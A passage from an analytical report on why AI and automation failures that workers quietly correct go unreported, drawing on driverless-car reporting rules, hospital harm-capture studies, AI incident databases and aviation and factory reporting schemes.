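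None of these laws requires a platform to report the moderation error, however many such errors it corrects each year. Content moderation is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the Digital Services Act's reporting template has no field for rejected flags.

A small change would also have kept the second event out of the reports. If the remote assistant had answered after 90 seconds, the stop would not have counted as a stoppage event, and every entry in the column would be "no", except possibly the one for a police notice.

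### Proposals for wider reporting

NHTSA plans to turn its order into a permanent regulation. It says it will keep considering the 30-second window during that process, and that the public may be able to comment on the regulation's scope once it publishes a proposal. That would be the most direct opportunity to add events other than crashes, although the agency's reply on near misses suggests it has little interest in adding them.

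In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Safety Data Act, which has not become law, would require companies to report mileage and unplanned stops as well as crashes. Senator Markey promised legislation on remote operations after the seven companies declined to say how often their staff step in. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 3061 in 2024, which would have put reporting requirements for collisions, traffic violations and disengagements into state law. The DMV has since adopted its own rules, which no longer require companies to report disengagements.

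A federal count of unplanned stops would face the same definition problem as California's. If Congress copied the DMV's wording, it would count stops involving tow trucks, while the commission's wording would yield a count of long waits and a dispute about how many of them mattered.

### The case for narrow thresholds

The most concrete reason for regulators to keep these definitions narrow is the work that reporting takes. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours of staff time, one from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. It expects about 5,400 initial reports a year on driverless vehicles and 3,700 on cars with driver assistance, which with updates would take 19,208 hours. At two hours each, reporting Waymo's 1,593 stoppages on a single day in San Francisco would have taken 3,186 hours, about a sixth of what the agency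 expects the whole industry to spend in a year.

That calculation assumes every stop needs a crash report, but a stop that ended harmlessly does not need legal review. California already accepts hard-braking events as rows in a data file, and it chose the contents so that companies could produce them automatically. Companies could report stops and remote answers in the same way, as monthly totals, with a written account only for the few that blocked an ambulance or lasted half an hour. Building and checking the export would be a real cost for a small company, but that cost would barely grow with the number of stops.

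Duplication is a related complaint. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that California's new reports overlap with NHTSA's and with other state and local reporting duties. Crash reports do overlap, and the DMV has dealt with much of the duplication by accepting copies of the federal reports. Reports of corrected failures overlap much less because the federal order does not require them.

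The argument about noise is stronger. NHTSA has read thousands of reports since 2021 and concluded that reports of minor bumps seldom contain information it can act on. The California DMV raised its threshold for hard braking because a sudden stop may be what a good driver would do, and a long list of such stops could mislead the public. Staff who have to read many reports of harmless events may also miss an important one.

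But noise is mainly a problem for an agency that reads events one at a time. A single answer from a remote worker about a closed lane means almost nothing. If the number of such answers per 1,000 miles doubles in the week after a software update, the increase is informative even if every answer was harmless, and the agency can detect it without reading them. Calculating that rate requires data on miles driven, which California collects and the federal order does not require.

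Narrow definitions are also harder to dispute. NHTSA wanted a definition of "crash" that would spare companies "subjective judgment calls", and it takes little judgment to tell whether an impact occurred. California's system-failure reports, by contrast, depend on the company's judgment of why its test driver took over. Any rule about corrections will have this problem. A rule can reduce it by relying on what a machine records, such as how long the car stood still and whether a person sent an answer. People can then review a sample of cases to judge whether help was necessary.

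Companies also say that the figures would expose trade secrets, but regulators already have ways to protect such information. NHTSA withholds parts of crash reports that companies claim as confidential. To explain why it may show a company's safety case to outside experts, the DMV cites exemptions in the public-records law and contracts that bind the experts to secrecy. If these protections are enough for a description of the whole safety system, they should be enough for a monthly count of remote answers. The public and cities would not see a confidential count, but the agency that grants the permit would.

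There is also a case for collecting only serious events and relying on follow-up questions for the rest. The agency can demand everything else once it sees a problem, and it avoids gathering data that it has no staff to read. NHTSA defends its order largely on this ground. The approach works for crashes, where the agency learns from the first report what to ask about, but it works badly for absorbed failures, because the worker who corrected the failure has usually prevented the event that would have prompted questions.

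## How many failures reporting systems miss

Even where a rule requires a report, somebody first has to notice the failure and recognize that the rule covers it. Otherwise, the failure goes unreported. The only way to find these missing failures is to count failures independently and check how many were reported. Researchers have done this in American hospitals by reviewing patients' records.

### Harm in the patients' records

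The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, who left a hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened their records for signs of trouble, such as a diagnosis that the patient did not have on arrival. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The count includes known side effects, so not all of the events were mistakes.

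HHS OIG described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether the hospital's incident reporting system had captured it. In total, 189 hospitals responded about 293 events. All 189 had a reporting system, but HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that these systems captured 40 of the events, or 14%.

Staff were no more likely to report the worst events than others. They reported only two of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. Whether an event happened at one obvious moment seems to have mattered more than its severity. Staff reported every fall, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Some administrators worried that this pattern would draw safety work toward falls and away from problems that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

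The hospitals' administrators gave these explanations for the missing reports:

| Explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report such events but did not this time | 25% |
| Staff could see no error | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The harm was slight, or staff had relieved it | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
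| Such events happen often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient had left | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |

The explanations are partly guesswork, because administrators were judging what their staff had thought two years earlier. For the 25% in the first row, they suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. The 14% may be somewhat too low, since a hospital could have lost a report or withheld it for fear of a lawsuit. But even if staff had reported everything in the first row, the systems would have captured only 38% of the events. Most of the missed events were ones that staff did not think of as reportable.

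The fourth row comes closest to absorbed failures, although by then the patient had already suffered some harm. If a nurse notices a wrong dose before giving it, the physicians reading the records have no injury to find, so the catch is missing from both the 293 events and the 40. The study therefore cannot show how often staff report such catches.

### The same question ten years on

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left a hospital in October 2018. Physicians found 299 harmful events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that hospitals captured 35% and missed 49%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* explains that HHS OIG could not tell whether the other 16% had been captured. The true capture rate was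 therefore between 35% and 51%. Hospitals often had no record of an event because they defined harm narrowly, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the follow-up published in July 2025.

That is much higher than 14%, and HHS OIG thinks hospitals have probably improved, but the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. The first covered incident reporting systems, while the second also counted "other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals flagged 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. So hospitals may have got better at finding harm without waiting for a report, and staff may be reporting no more than before.

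Staff still disagreed with the reviewers about what counts as harm. They did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and they could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness. Only 8% were events that hospitals said they should have captured. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that several hospitals required a report only for serious injury or death. In 2012, HHS OIG recommended a national list of potentially reportable events, and the responsible agencies agreed. Thirteen years later, OIG found that definitions still varied widely between hospitals.

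A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), follows the captured events further. The numbers shrink much as they did in the invented example of a company with 1,000 failures:

| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Hospitals answered questions about the event | 266 |
| The hospital had captured it | 94 |
| A federal or state rule also required an outside report | 15 |
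| The hospital made that report | 5 |

Hospitals reported another seven events voluntarily. In one of the ten cases with a missing required report, staff believed the patient had arrived with an infection, but reviewers dated it to more than three days after admission. In another, a patient died after a five-day delay to surgery, and the hospital could not confirm whether anyone had told the state. HHS OIG treated answers like that as "not reported", so a few reports may have gone uncounted. But it checked only events hospitals already knew about. If it had included reportable events they had missed, the five would have been a smaller share. In the earlier sample, which did include such events, hospitals had reported three of 35.

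Hospitals did not always learn from the events they captured. HHS OIG had enough information to trace what happened after 48 of the 94 captured events. Of those 48, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11.

Some failures go unreported even though someone noticed them. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work, lists among its titles a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that put a resident in the hospital with a major injury. Someone at the home must nearly always know about a fall that serious.

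### Looking for the antidote

A hospital can also find unreported harm by looking for the corrections it led to. With the Global Trigger Tool, which the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed in 2003, nurses and pharmacists search a patient's record for "triggers", such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. A trigger doesn't prove that care went wrong, but the reviewer reads more closely around it. A dose of an antidote, for example, may lead the reviewer to an overdose that nobody reported. A physician then checks the finding.

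Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, tested the Global Trigger Tool on the records of 795 patients from October 2004. Of the 393 harmful events they identified, the tool found 354, an automated search of billing and discharge codes found 35, and staff reports accounted for four, or 1%. None of the four staff reports concerned any of the eight deaths. At one hospital, a separate team examined everything on file about the patients. Of the patients this team found had suffered harm, the tool had identified 95% and staff reports none.

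All three hospitals had well-established safety programs, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. The study was not independent of the institute behind the tool, which helped pay for it and had some connection with every author. Record review also misses events that left nothing in the chart. Classen and colleagues point out that researchers who watch care directly find more harm than those who review records afterwards.

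The difference between 1% and 14% is a good reason not to quote either as *the* capture rate for hospitals. HHS OIG asked about each event individually and received evidence from specialized records, such as infection logs. It also studied older patients at many more hospitals. The measured rate can evidently differ several-fold depending on what a study accepts as a report.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

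Reviewers miss some events too, so their list does not give the total. *Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate a total from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. If one list has n₁ events, the other has n₂, and m are on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose driverless cars sometimes pass stopped school buses in a city. Over a year, the company's log holds 40 such events and cameras on the buses record 30, of which 12 are also in the log. The log therefore contains 12 of the cameras' 30 events, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all the events, the total must be 100. This table fills in the rest:

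| | In the log | Not in the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On camera | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not on camera | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two lists contain 58 different events between them, and the formula implies another 42 that are on neither, for a total of 100. Because the lists are short, chance alone makes that total uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130.

The estimate also depends on matching the entries correctly. If three of the 12 shared events look like separate ones because the company's clock and the camera's disagree, the overlap falls to nine and the estimate rises to 133. Matching also matters for the cars that first responders moved by hand during the San Francisco power cut. If the city's list has four cars and includes both of the ones Waymo knew about, the formula gives a total of four, but if it includes only one of them, the total is eight.

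The formula works only if some events were found by more than one method. Classen's counts for the three methods add up to 393, the total number of events, so no event is counted under more than one method. Either the methods found entirely different events or, more likely, the published table lists each event under only one method, even if others also found it.

### When both lists catch the same events

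The estimate of 100 depends on the assumption that being on camera makes an event neither more nor less likely to be in the log. That is often false, because some events are easier for everyone to see. Suppose there were really 200 passes. In 40 of them, the car drove straight past a bus with its stop arms fully out. In the other 160, it edged forward a moment before the arms had folded in. The log and the cameras both do much better with the blatant passes:

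| | Events | In the log | On camera | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
| Slight | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The last column contains fractions because it gives the expected average overlap. The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, but this time that is half the true number. An event on camera is probably blatant, and so likely to be in the log too. The large overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are, and 142 events are on neither.

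An analyst who knew about the two kinds of event could estimate them separately. The average overlaps would give the correct totals, 40 and 160. But a real pair of lists would have perhaps one slight event in common, which is too few to estimate slight events well, and those are the ones the analyst most wants to count. One match would give an estimate of 192, two would give 96, and none would give no estimate.

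Communication between the two sides has a similar effect. Suppose the company receives a citation for each event on camera, searches its recordings, and adds nine of the 18 events it had missed. The log now holds 49 events, 21 of them shared, and the estimate drops from 100 to 70. An outsider who applied the formula would conclude that there were fewer failures, when the company had only improved its records. In Austin, Waymo's monitoring had picked up a pass that drew no citation, so a comparison with the bus cameras might have been worthwhile. But the district mailed its citations to Waymo, so a fair comparison would have needed Waymo's list from before they arrived.

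The estimate can also be too high. If the log consists mostly of cars that requested help, and the cameras mostly catch cars that didn't because their software was too confident, few events will be on both lists. An overlap of four would give an estimate of 300. When both lists tend to include the same conspicuous failures, which seems to be the more common problem, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

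### How an AI failure gets into a database

The best-known public lists of AI failures depend heavily on the news. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes how two of them work. Members of the public submit cases to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and editors review the submissions and group news reports about the same event. The AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD launched in 2023, is largely automatic. A commercial service scans news worldwide, and software groups the articles into incidents and classifies the harm. Each incident's headline and summary come from the outlet whose website has the most traffic.

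An absorbed failure rarely produces a news story, so it has little chance of entering either list. The AI Incident Database usually requires that someone has reported the event elsewhere, but it accepts unreported "variants" of an incident it already lists if they involve the same system, causes and harm. A moderator could in principle add a wrong flag that way, but only after a similar failure had become public.

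A researcher who compared the two databases to estimate the total number of AI failures would get a number that is far too low. The databases are likely to share the failures that dozens of newspapers cover, and both will miss those that a nurse corrects.

The databases also make it hard to find workers in the incidents they record. In August 2024, the AI Incident Database held 721 incidents and had no filter for workers. Ledford searched it for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the matches, and classified 57 incidents as labor-related. All six that matched "scheduling" qualified, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. The OECD monitor has a label for workers, but it marks them as a group the incident affected, and it covers engineers who build AI under pressure as well as people whose jobs AI has changed. Neither database's labels, as Ledford describes them, would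 let a reader find the incidents in which a worker caught the error.

### Two accounts of one failure

Both databases have an entry on Discord's wrongful bans, in which a bug kept accounts banned after staff had cleared them. According to the AI Incident Database, the bug turned temporary upload restrictions into bans and "prevented cleared accounts from being restored automatically". The entry doesn't specify who cleared the accounts, but a careful reader could work out that somebody had. It cites an article in The Verge and Discord's explanation.

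The AI-written summary in OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* reports that the system falsely flagged harmless images, "bypassing human review". The bans did take effect before anyone had looked at the images, but Discord's staff reviewed them afterwards. The summary omits this review, and so omits the second half of the fault.

Someone who knew only the OECD entry would probably recommend that a person review each match, which Discord was already doing, whereas the other entry suggests repairing the broken connection between the reviewers' decisions and the accounts. A policymaker counting incidents by cause might therefore classify the same event as missing oversight or as a software fault, depending on the database.

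Each database counts the episode once, although it involved about 8,400 wrongful bans. This is sensible for a catalogue of distinct problems, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how often AI fails, because an incident can be one bad photograph or two months of bans.

### Which workers get a fix

In *No Simple Fix*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) used the AI Incident Database to study what happens after AI harms workers. They reviewed 577 incidents and found 71 in which a worker's own employer, or a platform the worker depended on, was responsible. They counted a case as fixed if the employer repaired the technology, stopped using it or compensated the worker. Some of these fixes are only first-order, since an employer can compensate a worker and leave the faulty system running.

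The paper examines which combinations of circumstances tended to go with a fix. When workers who were well paid or hard to replace challenged software that managed them, six of seven cases were fixed. In one of these cases, medical residents at Stanford protested after an algorithm gave them seven of the first 5,000 Covid vaccines. Workers without recognized expertise did best through the courts or regulators, where seven of nine cases against such software ended in a fix. These groups are tiny, and the paper's totals don't agree. One table puts the share of all incidents fixed at 26%, but the figures for particular groups imply 33 of the 71 incidents, or 46%.

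Judging staff reporting by public incidents makes it seem much more effective than it is. All three internal complaints by powerful workers about software that managed them led to a fix, as did all four about platforms' recommendation systems. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn against trusting these results. If an employer does nothing about an internal complaint, outsiders hear about it only if the worker then goes to a reporter or a court, and the case no longer looks like an internal complaint. Companies are more willing to talk about complaints that led to a fix.

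In three incidents where expert workers turned to the media, the employer had already ignored internal reports. One involved IBM's Watson Health, which had recommended wrong cancer treatments. Customers had complained, but the company dealt with the problem only after medical workers helped reporters investigate. Most of the 71 incidents became public because workers took them to the press. Cleaners and gig workers are less likely than doctors to know a journalist, so the failures they see are presumably even scarcer in the database than those professionals see.

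### The lawyers who checked

A larger study, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), looks for causes in the design of the software. The researchers started with all 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025, used a language model to pick out 286 that had happened at work, and matched 214 of these to particular job tasks. They also asked 202 workers what traits they would want in an AI doing such tasks, for example whether it should be practical or imaginative. The language model then read the news reports and judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of the traits workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened anyway.

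By this method, a mismatch with what workers wanted caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. The researchers attribute about three quarters of the mismatched tasks to developers, because developers in a survey of 197 preferred the trait workers did not want.

The 84% figure is less informative than it appears. In the most common mismatch, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", and almost any wrong answer could fit that description. Human checkers agreed closely with the language model's readings of news stories, but those stories rarely contain enough information to establish what would have happened with different software. The developers surveyed also may not have built any of the systems involved.

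The study's legal cases reveal the most about absorbed failures. In a typical case, an AI invents a court decision and a lawyer cites it in a filing. If a judge or an opponent notices, the case becomes news. A lawyer who looks up the citation and deletes it has met the same failure, but there is nothing to report, so it never enters the database. If most lawyers check their citations, the recorded incidents come from the minority who didn't, and a rise in incidents could mean either that the software is inventing more decisions or that fewer lawyers are checking.

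### A capture rate for corrected errors

These three studies begin with failures that had already reached a database, so they cannot establish what share of AI failures reaches one. That share is unknown for any particular AI system until someone makes an independent count of its failures, like the physicians' review of hospital records.

The hospitals' 14% describes injuries, mostly from care that had nothing to do with AI, so it isn't a reliable estimate for AI failures. The rate for absorbed failures could easily be lower, since a correction leaves no injured person to prompt a report. But where a machine records its own requests for help, the rate could be close to 100% without anyone filing a report.

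The hospital staff's reasons for not reporting probably apply to frontline exception handlers better than the percentages do. Nurses tended not to report what they expected or saw often. A moderator who has rejected the same wrong flag nine times today is unlikely to regard the tenth as an incident. So the most frequent failures may be among the least reported, even though removing their cause would save the most work.

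An employer could measure its own capture rate with a version of the hospitals' method. For example, a hospital that uses software to draft medical notes would save each draft and the version the clinician signed, then choose 1,000 pairs at random. Reviewers would decide which edits corrected an error and which only changed the style. If they found 80 corrected errors and four of them were in the reporting system, the capture rate would be 5%.

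Triggers could reduce the work of searching, as antidote orders do in searches for drug harm. A reviewer might start with drafts that the clinician changed heavily, refunds that differ from the amount a chatbot quoted, or floor robots that finished a route without using any water. In each case, some system already holds a trace of a possible correction, whether or not the worker had time to report it. This search would miss errors that nobody corrected, so reviewers would also have to check some of the drafts that clinicians signed unchanged.

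## Reporting schemes built for frontline staff

Organizations can search their records for failures that nobody reported. They can also make reporting easier and safer for the people who see failures, as American aviation has done for fifty years.

### The crew that missed the mountain

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning other pilots.

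The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program in spring 1975. Within four months it agreed to let NASA collect and process the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA was given this role because it could guarantee anonymity, so more people would report. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in most of the reports, but anyone can submit one.

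Reporters write their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Staff delete any other identifying details and destroy the original report after processing. The analysts are mostly experienced or retired aviation workers, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

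The returned strip can help a pilot who has broken a rule avoid a fine or suspension. The FAA may not use the report as evidence, though it can still act on what it learns from other sources, such as a controller's complaint. If it finds a violation, it will waive the penalty as long as the pilot can use the strip to prove that they reported the event to NASA within 10 days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

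People also file reports for reasons other than this limited protection. About 42% of reports involve no broken rules, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023, or 106,087 for the year. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so when its analysts see one, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. They sent 243 alerts in 2023, about one for every 440 reports. One concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met standards but that the markings might be hard to identify in bad weather, and promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert concerned two charts that gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. The FAA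 confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting the charts.

Either hazard could reach someone able to remove it even if no one had crashed or broken a rule. An inspector checking the taxiway against the standard would have passed it.

### Why ASRS cannot give rates

If reports of confusing taxiways double in a year, taxiways may have become more confusing, or pilots may have become more willing to report them. The reports alone can't show which, because people choose whether to submit them. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that valid conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, in which chance decides who is included.

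Air traffic controllers' share of ASRS reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, after they got their own reporting program, which passed reports on to NASA. By February 2026 their share was 3%. The number of problems controllers had surely did not rise and fall that much.

NASA does not verify ASRS reports. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ from the flight recorder data. It advises against using ASRS data to measure distributions or trends, but considers the data very effective for identifying hazards.

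For the same reason, the number of reports is a bad target. NASA regards the 2023 surge in reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, and the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation attributes a rise in its own reports since 2019 mainly to better reporting. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, treats a fall in reports as encouraging but promises to check that "Reporting Fatigue" is not the cause. Either interpretation can be right. But an employer who gives a bonus to the team with the fewest corrections will get fewer recorded corrections, regardless of how well the machine performs.

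### A cord that brings help

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, known as an andon. A lamp lights up and a team leader comes to help. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains that the line keeps moving in the meantime and stops at a fixed point only if they have not solved the problem by then. The pull is first of all a request for help, although most guides to the cord emphasize the worker's power to stop production. Pulling the cord takes a second and brings the worker an immediate benefit, which is true of few incident forms.

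In 2007 the BBC compared Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, with a truck factory that Ford had recently opened in Dearborn, Michigan. It counted roughly 2,000 cord pulls every week at Georgetown and only two at Dearborn. The Toyota figure is uncertain, because Gemba Academy, a training company, cites a figure of 5,000 a day from a virtual tour of the plant. On either figure, the gap between the two plants is far too big to be explained by a difference in the number of problems on their lines.

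Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) recounts that Ford worked with former Georgetown staff for a couple of years before opening the plant, and created team leaders to answer the cord pulls. The BBC blamed "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. The team leader role later disappeared, after Ford compared the plant unfavorably with a sister plant that had no team leaders. This history is secondhand, but an employee of a truck maker in the Toyota group described a similar problem in an online review, complaining that team leaders were usually covering someone else's station, which would leave nobody free to answer a pull.

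A content moderator could have something like an andon button, which would send a strange case to a senior colleague and pause the moderator's quota. It would work only if the colleague did not also have a quota.

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, copied the idea after its executives saw a Toyota worker stop the line. Until then, most employees had expected punishment for reporting their own mistakes, and incident reports typically sat on a shelf for months, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*. Under the new system, anyone who saw actual or potential harm to a patient could send an alert by phone or online. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* stresses that staff were obliged to do so. The hospital received its 50,000th alert in September 2014. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that by the end of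 that year the hospital was averaging 879 alerts, apparently per month, and had set a goal of 1,000. Without a comparison hospital, we can't tell how much of the growth in reporting came from the system. The goal also gives staff a reason to send trivial alerts.

### What gets hospital staff to report

In a South Australian trial, researchers first asked doctors and nurses what stopped them from reporting. The staff cited fear of discipline, lack of time and lack of feedback. The researchers then made several changes at once in ten hospital units and left ten others unchanged as a comparison group. Staff could fill in a one-page form instead of the old three-page one, or phone a nurse at any hour. Some unit managers had allegedly used reports against their staff, so reports now went to the hospital's patient safety manager first, and staff could leave out their names. Staff learned what had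 come of the reports through newsletters and meetings.

Over 40 weeks, the reporting rate on wards with the new system rose by 60 reports per 10,000 bed days more than the rate in the comparison units (95% confidence interval 24 to 97). In emergency departments, the extra rise was 40 per 10,000 visits. Reporting did not improve in intensive care. In the units with the new system, the share of reports that were about falls dropped from 36% to 24% even though the number of reported falls doubled, so staff had begun to report a wider range of problems.

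Because every unit got the whole package, the trial can't establish which change had the largest effect, though some results offer clues. Staff filed 1,005 reports on the short form and 264 by phone, and the average call took more than nine minutes. Only six reports came through an online form that the researchers tried in intensive care. Three units held at least three feedback sessions for doctors, and doctors there filed more reports than those in the other seven units combined. But doctors filed only 57 reports in all, and keen doctors may have come to more sessions. No one used the paper form anonymously in hospitals where only one unit took part, perhaps because colleagues would have guessed who had written it.

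Most other evidence on these features is self-reported. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, a survey of health workers, 31% said a lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting, and 30% blamed long, complex forms. Training has had mixed results. Residents at one hospital filed 44 reports in the eight months after a patient safety course, up from 19 in the eight months before, according to *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, but that was still only about one report for every three residents. *Do specialty registrars change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards reporting incidents* describes a two-day course that improved the attitudes of 33 trainee specialists but had no significant effect on their behaviour.

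None of these studies isolated the effect of setting aside time for reporting. The case for doing so is mostly that reporting a problem can take longer than a typical task. According to the Harvard Gazette, the nurses Anita Tucker observed spent an average of two minutes on a task, while documenting a problem could take seven. At Toyota's truck plant in San Antonio, a guide told visitors that workers make improvements when the line is down or during overtime.

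### Reports that nobody can act on

More reports do little good if nobody fixes the problems reported. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review of incidents with medical technology, found no relevant studies of what influences whether health workers resolve those incidents.

In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) tested a program to collect problems from staff and solve them. Senior managers at 19 randomly selected hospitals visited wards, watched the work, held meetings about safety and decided with staff what to do next. Over 18 months, the hospitals listed 1,245 problems. On average, nurses' ratings of how well their unit was improving fell relative to those at hospitals without the program.

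Ratings improved where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, and where senior managers took responsibility for resolving problems. Concentrating on the most valuable problems did not help. Hospitals did not choose these approaches at random, so the pattern may partly reflect how well each hospital was run. The ratings also measured nurses' opinions, not patients' health. Still, the results suggest that a robotaxi company starting such a scheme should probably fix a few small annoyances in the first month, even if an analyst could name bigger problems.

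Hospitals also receive too many trivial reports. They typically get thousands of reports a year, many about similar low-risk events, and only 32–65% contain usable information about causes, according to Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*. Their remedy is to focus reporting on one kind of medication error, which each nursing unit chooses. For three months, the unit's nurses report every instance, including near misses. Investigators interview nurses for 10 to 15 minutes each during the shift, and the unit then hears what will change. Early tests on three units showed that this was practical, and a randomized trial with 20 units followed. Airport cleaners could similarly report every time a robot stops at a new sign, and leave all other faults unreported until the next round.

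### Collecting corrections without a report

Moderators and remote assistants make their corrections in software, which can log each one automatically but can't record why they disagreed. An employer could ask them for a reason code, chosen from a short list such as "misread the scene", "applied the wrong rule" or "can't tell".

Asking staff after every correction would take a lot of their time and might do harm. In Beck's experiment, people who had to type in a correct figure rejected fewer wrong figures. It would be better to ask after a random one in twenty corrections and after some approvals, so that agreeing with the machine is not always quicker.

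Suppose staff make 10,000 corrections a month and answering a question about one takes 15 seconds. Asking every time would take about 42 hours a month, while asking one time in twenty would take about two. If a tenth of all corrections had the same cause, the 500 answers would usually give an estimate between 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to decide what to fix first. But the sample would have a 60% chance of missing a cause behind only ten corrections a month. Voluntary reports are most useful for rare hazards like this, because one worried person can describe a hazard that the sample missed.

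Reviewers should also check a sample of the codes against recordings, since a hurried worker may pick the first code on the list.

Alarms on sudden rises, like Waymo's for dark traffic signals, need no answers from workers, but they do need sensible thresholds. If a company tracks 200 types of correction that each average 40 a day and sets every alarm at 60, one of them will go off by chance roughly every three days.

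### A minimal record

The record of one correction need not be long. In this invented example, a driverless car stops at roadworks:

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Case number, time and place | 20417, 8:14 a.m., Fifth and Main | Software |
| Software version | 7.2 | Software |
| What the system did or proposed | Proposed the left lane | Software |
| How the case reached a person | The car asked | Software, or the worker if nobody asked |
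| What the person did | Chose the right lane | Software |
| Reason | Misread the cones | Worker, for a sample |
| Could the system have coped alone? | No | Reviewer, for a sample |
| Was the case within its stated limits? | Yes, limits of March 1 | Engineer |
| What happened next | Fixed in version 7.3, worker told June 4 | Engineer |

The version number would have helped the airport managers who suspected that software updates made their robots hit things. The last field holds the reply to the worker, and a manager can count the records where it is blank.

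Two of the fields help to separate a *design limit*, a case that the system was never meant to handle alone, from a *defect*, a failure in a case that it was meant to handle:

| | The system asked for help | The system went ahead and was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside its stated limits | Design limit, handled as intended | Defect: it did not recognize its limit |
| Within its stated limits | Defect, or too much caution | Defect: it got the case wrong |

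The question about whether the car would have coped alone determines how to classify cases in the lower left cell. If the car would have chosen the correct lane without help, it was too cautious, and if not, it has a defect. In the example, the car proposed the wrong lane at ordinary roadworks, so engineers should treat this as a defect even though the car was right to ask for help.

A company could avoid counting failures as defects by narrowing the stated design limits afterwards, so the record includes the date of the limits in force. Some design limits are also worth removing. If a floor robot is only meant to work in corridors without obstacles, stopping at a new sign is not a defect, but an airport that puts up signs every week might want a robot without that limit.

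### Keeping the log from becoming surveillance

A log of corrections also shows how fast each person works and how often they disagree with the machine. If managers use it for discipline, workers will learn to make corrections that look good. ASRS avoids this by separating the name from the report, and an employer could do the same by giving engineers a copy of the log without names. Managers could judge individual performance separately, such as with planted test cases, if each person gets enough of them.

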